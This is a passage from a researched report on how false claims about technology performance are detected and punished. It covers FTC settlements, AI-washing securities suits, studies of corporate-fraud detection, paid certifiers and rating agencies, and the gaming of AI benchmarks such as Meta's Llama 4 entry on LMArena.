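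The lack of refunds was partly due to a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that under the law the FTC used against Evolv, courts can stop present and future violations but cannot order payment for past ones. Ferguson supported the settlement but thought that even letting schools cancel was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and said the case concerned old marketing language, not whether its scanners worked.

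IntelliVision's claims were easier to check. NIST tests face-recognition software that companies submit and publishes the results, and IntelliVision had submitted its own in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC's case, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, relied largely on those results. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not millions of faces as advertised. IntelliVision had made some of these claims since late 2018, about six years before the FTC acted. Its customers included manufacturers of home-security systems, who had the expertise to look up the NIST results, but the false claims continued until the FTC compared them with those results.

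According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025), the FTC's settlement order, which became final in January 2025, bans IntelliVision from making such claims unless it relies on competent testing. "Bias" can mean several things, including unequal error rates and unequal treatment. Ferguson argued that because IntelliVision hadn't said which it meant, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation.

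Pieces sold hospitals software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment. The company's error rate figure referred to hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model presents as fact. Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but the state settled without a penalty. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it had reported its error rate accurately, and accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement in a press release.

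An outsider would struggle to settle that dispute. Suppose the 0.001% means one severe error per 100,000 summaries. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error:

(1 − 0.00001)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

If a doctor needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking them all would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A company could check them with software, but its figure would be only as accurate as the software. The evidence rule suits claims like this because a regulator can ask how the company arrived at the number without measuring the true rate.

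### Enforcement since 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and change or drop those that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, the first order it had set aside under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The reversal has limited bearing on accuracy claims. The FTC had accused Rytr of providing a tool that people could use to write fake reviews, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) explains, but had not accused it of exaggerating how well the tool worked.

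Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* records that the FTC said at the time it would still act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. The Workado order supports this, because the FTC approved it after the change of administration, with Ferguson as chairman.

The bigger weakness, which predates the new policy, is that a company could make a false claim, keep the revenue and promise to stop. None of the four companies had to pay a penalty or a refund in these settlements. The FTC can seek penalties for a first offence from companies it has formally warned, which is the purpose of its notice on product claims. Most other companies risk a fine only once they are under an order.

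### What investors have to prove

Investors can win far larger sums. Most of their suits rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main US law against securities fraud. They must prove that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a specific false or misleading statement, and that it caused them to lose money once the truth came out. If nobody exposes an exaggerated accuracy figure, the share price doesn't fall in response, so investors have no loss to sue over.

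The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 makes these suits hard to start. Investors must set out detailed facts that strongly suggest the defendant knew the claim was false or was reckless about its truth, generally before they can demand the company's internal documents. Misra faced a similar difficulty with the Horizon fault records. Companies are also not liable to investors for puffery, because courts assume that no reasonable investor relies on it.

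Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) describes some rulings that show how much detail judges expect from plaintiffs. In 2024 a court dismissed claims that Tesla had exaggerated its cars' ability to drive themselves. A former insider said the company's Autopilot department "absolutely" knew this, but the court found the allegation too vague.

Investors went to court over claims that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, had made about its cars. The judge rejected their challenge to the phrase "safer than a human driver" because they had described the cars' erratic driving without comparing it with how people drive. The judge also rejected their challenge to "fully driverless", since Cruise had explained that this meant only that nobody sat behind the wheel. But the judge let them challenge a statement by Cruise's chief executive that the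 cars operated with "the human out of the loop", because people were helping to operate them.

Employees' accounts helped investors who sued GigaCloud, an online marketplace that said it used "complex AI software". The employees described manual calculations that took 100 IT staff to maintain, and the judge allowed the part of the case about AI to continue. Cases about health-record software also depended on people who had seen the product in use. Lewis, Bongiorno and colleagues concluded in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules* (mid-2026) that courts were still treating AI like any other subject, and that suits survived only when they cited concrete statements and internal facts that contradicted those statements.

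### How many suits, and how they end

*AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the economic consultancy Charles River Associates, counts 87 US class actions over AI-related statements from 2021 to March 2026. The yearly number fell from 14 in 2021 to 9 in 2023, then rose to 23 in 2024 and dipped to 21 in 2025. AI-related suits made up about a tenth of all securities class actions in 2024 and 2025.

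Most of these cases were not mainly about accuracy. In 67 of them, investors complained about statements concerning demand for AI products or the revenue they would bring in. Only 37 cases involved "AI washing", or exaggerating a product's AI capabilities, and seven involved claims about validation. (A case can fall into several categories.) Investors care about a product's accuracy mainly when it affects sales, so these suits are an unreliable check on technical claims.

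The Law360 article, by lawyers at Alston & Bird, covers nine early rulings on companies' requests to dismiss AI-related cases, and judges granted all nine at least in part. This seems to conflict with a finding by Cornerstone Research, another consultancy, reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026). Cornerstone found that courts dismissed AI-related suits less often than other securities suits and that companies settled them more often.

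Both can be true because they count different things. A judge who throws out ten challenged statements and keeps two has partly granted the request to dismiss, but the case continues. If the company then settles, Cornerstone's data would show a settlement. The General Motors and GigaCloud cases survived in part and still count among the nine.

Definitions may not explain one smaller disagreement. The Alston & Bird lawyers said AI cases were no more likely than average to survive, but nine rulings are too few to establish that. If half of ordinary suits survive, six or more in a group of nine would survive by chance about a quarter of the time. Cornerstone's pattern could change, since many recent cases are still open. The lawyers who reported that pattern represent investors, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such suits succeed. A settlement does not prove that the company's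 claims were false, because companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

A false claim can be exposed quickly when another party is able to deny it. In January 2026 Richtech Robotics announced a partnership with Microsoft, and two days later an article reported Microsoft's denial. Claims about a product's abilities take longer to resolve. Investors sued Apple over its promises of a more capable Siri, its voice assistant, arguing that Apple had no working version when it made them. As of May 2026, the court had not yet ruled on whether to dismiss the case.

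### CrowdStrike's claims about testing

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, disrupting airlines, hospitals and police departments. The company's shares fell sharply, and investors sued, arguing that it had misled them about how carefully it tested its software. The investors treated the product as conventional security software in their lawsuit, but AI developers make similar statements about testing before release.

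In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case, although the investors could file an amended complaint. They had challenged 15 statements. A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* reports that the judge ruled some of those about testing were puffery and the investors had taken others out of context. For example, CrowdStrike had mentioned a "quality assurance team" in a passage about accessibility, which didn't mean that the team tested updates. The judge also found that a web page praising a careful method of releasing software was an educational article and did not indicate that CrowdStrike used the method.

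Only two of CrowdStrike's statements could count as false. The company had told government regulators that it met their requirements, which included testing updates before release, sending them out in phases and keeping a dedicated quality-assurance team. These commitments were specific enough for investors to compare with what the company did. CrowdStrike argued that its regulators had authorised it, but the judge replied that it had allegedly obtained the authorisation with a false statement, much as eClinicalWorks had allegedly obtained its certificate. The investors still lost because they had not given strong enough reason to believe that executives knew the statements were untrue or were reckless about whether they were true.

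CrowdStrike's general assurances about testing therefore did not become actionable, even after a catastrophic failure. If the company had published a figure, such as the share of updates it tested on customers' machines before release, investors would have had a specific claim to disprove.

### Stricter liability for share offerings

Securities law is much stricter about the documents a company uses to sell shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, the main disclosure document filed with the US securities regulator, contained an important false statement or a misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to show that the company knew the document was false or misleading, and they usually don't have to show that they read it.

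An honest mistake is no defence for the company. Its directors and the banks that managed the sale can generally escape liability if they investigated with reasonable care. This gives them a reason to question technical claims before investors see them, though they may lack the skill to do it well.

For investors who still hold their shares when they sue, the basic formula for damages is:

damages per share = price paid (up to the offering price) − value when the suit begins

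An investor who has already sold their shares calculates damages using the sale price instead of the later value. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement made the shares fall. Investors also have to prove that their shares came from the offering, which becomes difficult once earlier shareholders start selling their own shares on the same market.

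CRA found Section 11 claims in 22 of its 87 cases, a higher rate than in securities class actions generally. It suggested that AI companies may sell shares more often, or that their descriptions of a new technology may attract more scrutiny. In one of these cases, investors in ON24, a company that runs online events, argued that it had described existing problems with its customers as future risks. Warning that something might happen doesn't protect a company if it has already happened.

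### Anthropic's flotation

Shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anyone who bought those shares can sue under Section 11 if the registration statement misdescribed the company's models in a way that mattered to investors.

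In an amended version of that document, filed on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so the statement is largely an opinion about the future. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can still be misleading if the company doesn't sincerely hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis that investors would expect to know. Anthropic disclosed the basis for its judgement, which makes a challenge harder, but the legal protection that listed companies normally have for forecasts does not apply to initial public offerings.

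Anthropic publishes most of its benchmark scores and safety evaluations in documents that accompany its models. Section 11 covers these only if they form part of the registration statement. Otherwise investors must sue under Section 10(b) and prove that the defendant knew a claim was false or was reckless about its truth. The flotation also makes Section 10(b) suits easier to bring, because courts generally presume that the price of shares in an efficient public market reflected the company's public statements. Investors therefore don't each have to prove that they relied on a particular score.

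If a misdescribed flaw in a model came to light and the shares were worth $60 when investors sued, their losses would be up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion across the whole offering, before any reduction for losses with other causes. By comparison, the maximum penalty for one breach of the Workado order is $53,088.

No investor suit over Anthropic's offering documents is publicly known as of early December 2026, and a strong one so soon would be surprising. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the shares about 45% above the offering price on 4 December, so investors who still held them had no damages to claim under the damages formula. A few who sold during a dip below $83 in the first week may have lost money, but they would still have to identify a false statement.

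Even a successful suit by investors would compensate shareholders rather than people harmed by a model. If a mistaken safety evaluation led to injuries among outsiders but didn't affect the share price, investors would have no reason to sue.

### Why vague claims are safer

Workado's advertisements also called its detector "one of the most trusted in the industry". The FTC quoted that phrase in its complaint but based its charge on the 98% figure. CrowdStrike's investors likewise had the most success challenging the company's specific statements to regulators, and little success challenging its general assurances. A cautious company could reasonably decide to publish fewer numbers.

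According to *FTC Order Provisions* (1987), a law-review article on earlier FTC cases, advertisers "fall back to less obvious forms" of misrepresentation when regulators ban an explicit form.

A precise claim is safe if it is no broader than the evidence. Workado could have truthfully advertised about 98% accuracy on research summaries written by people or ChatGPT, but few marketers would have paid for that. Cruise's definition of "fully driverless" similarly protected the company. Ferguson's approach to "bias" would also make some ambiguous claims risky, though it probably wouldn't apply to a word like "trusted".

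A benchmark score, such as those Meta published for Llama 4, is specific enough to disprove, but a claim like "our safest model yet" probably is not. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk makes specific claims riskier for AI developers. Unless a law or a customer requires the figures, a developer can lower its legal risk by publishing less about how its models performed, which also leaves outsiders with less to check.

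## Studies of how much is caught, and by whom

Nobody has measured how many false claims about technology performance escape detection, and collecting more cases like Workado, Volkswagen and Horizon would not reveal the number. Economists have tried to measure it for company accounts, and have studied related questions about pollution, bond ratings and consumer seals.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

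Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 investor lawsuits filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against large US companies and removed those that looked frivolous, such as suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then searched the news coverage of each case, about 800 articles per case, to identify who first prompted its exposure. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

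In 152 cases, the exposure came from someone other than the company's own management or board:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
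| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes checking accounts, together found fewer than one in five of the cases. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in the course of other work, so finding it takes them little extra effort. Journalists mattered most in the biggest scandals. Weighting each case by the fines and settlements it led to raises the journalists' share to 24% and lowers the auditors' to 7%.

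Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblower suits are possible because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful whistleblowers in the sample who sued on the government's behalf received $46.7 million on average. Without the prospect of a reward, employees can expect to end up worse off, since 82% of those who gave their names said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Congress strengthened legal protection against retaliation in 2002, but this had no visible effect on how many employees spoke up.

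Auditors also had reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. But after the Enron scandal, new standards gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of detections rose from 6% to 24%, so they could evidently find more when the rules and public attention pushed them to.

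The table covers only frauds that became public. It omits frauds that nobody found, and auditors get no credit for quietly making a client correct its accounts before publication. Almost all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the 216 may have been careless or mistaken rather than fraudulent.

### Estimating what nobody found

The same researchers used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate the number of undetected cases. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms and audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. When it collapsed after the Enron scandal, all its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to search for old problems. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for similar fraud.

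Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared these companies with similar ones that had used other auditors. The calculation starts from a simple relationship:

share of companies committing fraud = share caught / chance that a fraud is caught

Researchers can see what share of companies is caught committing fraud, but they have to infer the chance that a fraudulent company is caught. Suppose 100 of 1,000 former Andersen clients and 100 of 1,000 other companies are committing fraud. Intense scrutiny of the former Andersen clients exposes all 100 frauds, while ordinary scrutiny of the other companies exposes 33. Researchers see only the 100 and the 33, but if both groups were equally dishonest, they can divide 33 by 100 to get the chance of being caught under ordinary scrutiny, 33%.

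The real data covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The researchers used four definitions of misconduct and counted cases that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The number of cases in each group can be calculated from the totals and ratios they published.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
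| Securities fraud detected through an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrections to accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Investor lawsuits for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The researchers' best estimate, which pools the first two rows, is that a third of frauds come to light (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later caught. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud each year, whether caught or not.

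One of the method's two assumptions is that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. It surely missed some, and correcting for that would raise the estimated share of fraud that goes undetected. If it exposed only 80% of those frauds, the ordinary chance of detection would be about 26% instead of 33%.

The other assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients, is more vulnerable, because if it is wrong, the estimated share of hidden fraud could be too high. Dyck and colleagues tested it with eight indicators of fraud from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, and found no statistically significant difference. These checks are fairly convincing, but they can't rule out that nervous new auditors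 corrected accounts that a calmer auditor would have accepted.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. If auditors had detected five frauds among Andersen's former clients instead of seven, the ratio in the first row would be 0.41. The 10% figure also comes from dividing the rate of investor lawsuits by a ratio for other types of misconduct. With the lawsuits' own ratio of 0.47, the estimate would be that about 7% of companies were committing fraud. In a draft of the same paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. In all versions, more than half of frauds stay hidden, and that is probably as much as the data can support.

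### When customers punish a company

Even a low chance of detection can deter fraud if the punishment is heavy enough. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 US enforcement actions for false financial records that began between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average when the misconduct became public. The researchers estimated how much the false accounts had inflated the share price and how much investors expected the company to pay in legal penalties. They attributed the rest of the loss to damaged reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders would now demand better terms or go elsewhere.

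For a company worth $1 billion, a typical loss of $380 million would consist of about $93 million for the correction to its true value, $33 million for legal penalties and $253 million for lost reputation. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. But the estimate of lost reputation is what remains after subtracting the other two amounts from the total, so an error in either also changes it.

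These figures allow a rough test of whether fraud pays. When exposed, a company lost each dollar by which it had inflated its value, plus a further $3.08. If nobody notices, shareholders who sell in time gain the dollar at the buyers' expense. Fraud therefore breaks even for shareholders when the chance of exposure is about 25%, since 0.25 × 3.08 ≈ 0.75 × 1. They lose on average if the chance is one in three, and roughly break even if it is one in four, as in the 2014 draft. The calculation is only illustrative because the two studies define misconduct differently. An executive who sells shares early may also profit from a fraud even when everyone else loses.

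Companies that pollute illegally seem to lose far less. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that these companies' value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so little or none of the loss came from damaged reputation. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Share prices fell by 1.69% on average at the first report of an allegation. Penalty figures were available for only 148 cases, and the reports came from a single newspaper, which probably favoured newsworthy violations.

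Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this result with the original data and found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases either. They also found that legal penalties, which are the main deterrent if customers don't punish pollution, had shrunk relative to the companies' market value.

The usual explanation is that people stop dealing with a company when they fear being cheated themselves. A lender who learns that a borrower's accounts are false has reason to charge more interest, but a customer who learns that a paint factory poisoned a river still gets the same paint. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* (Jones and Rubin, 2001) also found no significant market reaction to environmental incidents, and concluded that the market punishes only actions that harm customers or suppliers.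 None of these studies isolated the effect of who was harmed, so other differences between fraud and pollution could contribute. But the results from two samples of violations and a separate study of incidents are all consistent with the usual explanation.

The explanation also fits Volkswagen, which sold more cars than any rival the year after its emissions fraud became public. Several other false claims hurt people who were not the seller's customers. Hospitals bought the oximeters that misread dark skin, and the Post Office bought the software that ruined subpostmasters. In such cases a seller can keep its customers' goodwill after the harm is known, unless the customers have to pay for the harm.

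### When the checked company pays

In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from their boilers. Engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did.

The auditors cheated by reporting readings just below the limit, which attract less suspicion than very low ones. Duflo and colleagues found that 73% of the auditors' dust readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Auditors even reported such readings for some very clean plants, probably because making up a number cost less than measuring. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000.

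The researchers argue that the four changes they tested, from random assignment of auditors to surprise rechecks, depend on one another. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and still report false ones. Rechecks would do less if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Even all four changes together did not end the cheating, since 39% of the auditors' dust readings were still suspiciously close to the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, cut pollution the most, so honest audits probably worked partly because the regulator acted on them.

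Seals that companies pay for can also attract less trustworthy companies. In the 2000s the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company, with about half a million other sites. Automated safety ratings, based on problems such as spam and harmful downloads, classed 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman argued that this was because TRUSTe checked applicants lightly and dubious sites had more to gain from a seal than sites people already trusted. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly safer than average.

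TRUSTe's seal covered privacy practices, not quite what the safety ratings measured, so a site could have deserved the seal and still sent spam. But the FTC later found other evidence of lax checking, and in 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 over allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised.

### Shopping for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that turned mortgages into bonds could engage in "ratings shopping", asking several agencies for a provisional opinion and publishing only the most favorable. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The ratings were badly wrong, but an honest agency could also have failed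 to foresee the fall in house prices.

Better evidence comes from comparing bonds with different numbers of ratings. In a 2016 paper, Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan studied mortgage bonds from the years before the crisis. Below the top grade, bonds with a single rating later lost more than bonds with several, as one would expect if their issuers had discarded worse opinions. Investors had demanded a higher return on these single-rated bonds from the start, and that return predicted the losses better than the rating did. Some buyers evidently suspected that issuers had been selective.

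The effect of the payment itself is easiest to see in an older episode. In the early 1970s Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ones. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase came in bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker finances, where the agency had most reason to please the issuer. The study covers one change at one agency, but comparing ratings of the same bond rules out many other explanations.

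Research on later ratings is consistent with this. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Another, on complex mortgage-related securities, found that an agency's internal monitoring staff judged risk more accurately than the staff who dealt with clients, so the agency had better information than it published.

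In 2010 the US Senate voted for a system in which a public board would assign rating agencies to certain bonds, much as auditors were assigned in Gujarat. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

### Testers that insurers set up

Insurers lose money when a dangerous product passes a safety test, so they have a reason to want strict tests. In 1893 the engineer William Henry Merrill inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair, when faulty wiring was a new and feared cause of fires. Fire insurers then paid for a small laboratory, which he opened in 1894 and which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It tested products, published safety standards, and later sent inspectors to factories unannounced to check that the products sold still matched the sample that had passed.

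Manufacturers came to pay for UL's tests, which made it another certifier paid by the companies whose products it checks. Its label kept its value because insurers, building inspectors and large retailers insisted on it and could have stopped if they lost trust in it. No controlled study shows how many fires UL prevented, so the evidence that it worked is largely the wide adoption of its standards.

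UL could also be fooled. Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of circuit breakers with UL labels to American homes, and for years UL missed that the company had obtained many of its listings by deceptive means. Reliance Electric disclosed the deception in 1980, after buying the company and examining its records. The change of owner had the same effect as the change of auditor at Andersen's clients, because the newcomer had no past approval to defend.

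The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is less dependent on the companies whose products it tests. American car insurers founded it in 1959 and still pay for it, and it usually buys the cars it crashes from dealers. Carmakers can't choose a different tester or withhold a bad result. The institute also compares its ratings with deaths on the road. By its calculation, a driver in a car with the best rating in its original frontal test is 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car with the worst. Differences in who buys which cars could explain part of this gap, but few of the certifiers in the technology cases attempted a similar comparison.

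Carmakers still tuned their cars to the test. In 2012 the institute introduced a harder one, in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Only three of the first 11 cars it tested did well. Makers soon strengthened their designs, and many models earned the top rating. In 2016, to see whether passengers had benefited too, the institute repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small sport-utility vehicles with top driver-side ratings. Only one, a Hyundai Tucson, protected the passenger as well as the driver. In a Toyota RAV4, the wreckage pushed 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's.

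The carmakers had not cheated, and the institute had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that was faster. Buyers could still have been misled, because a top rating for frontal protection sounded as if it covered both front seats. The institute began rating passenger protection in 2017, and carmakers responded by strengthening that side too. It could change the test quickly because it didn't need the industry's consent or a new law. Even so, the gap had lasted about four years, and the institute found it only by running a test the carmakers had not prepared for.

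### Whether liability adds anything

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that, for products sold in large numbers, lawsuits may add more cost than benefit if insurers, regulators and customers already push companies towards safety. They reasoned that regulators can set standards for such products and that bad publicity will hurt sales, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little. Many victims also have insurance that covers part of their losses. They estimated that delivering a dollar to a victim through the legal system costs about a dollar in legal and administrative expenses. They also cited research on cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine that had found no clear evidence that liability made the products safer.

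John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought the evidence from three industries was too thin to show that liability does not deter, and that Polinsky and Shavell had undervalued what lawsuits do for victims. In their view, a person injured by a defective product has a right to hold the seller to account, and an insurance payment does not satisfy that right. They also doubted that markets and regulators would work as well without lawsuits to back them up.

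Much of the disagreement is about whether checks other than liability are strong in a particular market. Polinsky and Shavell's argument seems reasonable for car safety, where an independent tester publishes ratings that buyers understand. It applies poorly to the ASR hip, because the FDA cleared one version without a clinical trial and surgeons kept using both after the Australian registry's warnings. The research on pollution shows another problem with the argument. Bad publicity costs a company little when the harm falls on bystanders, so removing liability would leave regulation as almost the only check.

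### How far the findings apply to technology

Two-thirds of corporate frauds stay hidden, but multiplying the known technology cases by three would not give a reliable total, because corporate frauds are detected in different ways. Large listed companies must publish audited accounts in a standard form, and lawyers look for misstatements whenever the share price drops sharply. False profits also tend to be exposed when a company runs short of cash. An oximeter that reads too high on dark skin causes no comparable financial crisis, and few people look for the error. For products like that, the share of errors found is probably well below a third. It may be higher for processors, because buyers and rivals can rerun the tests.

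Corporate fraud is also a narrower subject than mismeasured performance. The Andersen comparison can reveal misstatements that a sceptical new auditor would recognise, but repeating an unsuitable test will give the same wrong answer. Exposing the RAV4's weak passenger side required a different test, and much of the gap in Epic's figures emerged only with a different definition of sepsis.

The large reputational penalty for false accounts should carry over best to products, such as servers, whose buyers are the ones deceived and can switch to another seller. Epic's customers were also deceived but could not easily leave, so the company had much less to fear from losing their trust.

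The findings on who pays the checker probably apply more widely, since they agree across smokestacks, websites and bonds. Rechecking, the remedy, is harder to transfer. It works in Gujarat because a second engineer can put the same instrument in the same chimney within a couple of weeks. A software maker may have changed the product by then, or may refuse access to it. A bond rating is a forecast, so nobody can recheck it until the outcome is known. For the same reason, it is the closest of the three to a judgement that an AI model is safe to release.

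## Benchmark scores of frontier AI models

Anyone with access to an AI model can recheck its benchmark scores at once, which is not possible with bond ratings, but few people do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up can cause such gaps, and the published results for 96.5% of the pairs omitted at least one basic setting that a second tester would need.

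### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that visitors can't judge a model by its reputation, because the site reveals the names only after the vote.

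Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead gives each model a rating *R* and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The site calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that have never been matched against each other. But a vote records only which answer the visitor preferred, and people may prefer a long, friendly answer to a more accurate one.

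### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, which the blogger Willison reprinted in *Llama 4*, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model scored an ELO of 1417 on LMArena. That put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anyone could download Maverick, and testers soon noticed that LMArena was using a different version, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. News sites were reporting the mismatch by 7 April, so detection took about two days. On 8 April LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes on the model, with the answers, and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

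LMArena can adjust its ratings for length and formatting. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this adjustment moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. LMArena also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Neighbouring models often have very similar scores, so the 30-place gap between the two versions makes the difference in their scores look larger than it is.

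LMArena promised to update its policies, which had not expressly forbidden customised versions. Meta had labelled its entry experimental. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a more serious accusation, that the company had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks' test questions. He blamed uneven results elsewhere on services that were still setting the model up. Some early outside tests did score Llama 4 unfairly low. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, raised the smaller Scout model's score on its index from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers worded as "The best answer is A".

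Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in an interview reported in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, which was about training on test questions. LeCun may not have known this first-hand. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

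LeCun described consequences only within Meta, where the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in the people involved and sidelined the generative AI group. A legal case over the LMArena score would have been difficult, because the score was real, the announcement attributed it to an experimental version, and people who downloaded the model had paid nothing.

### Picking the best of 27

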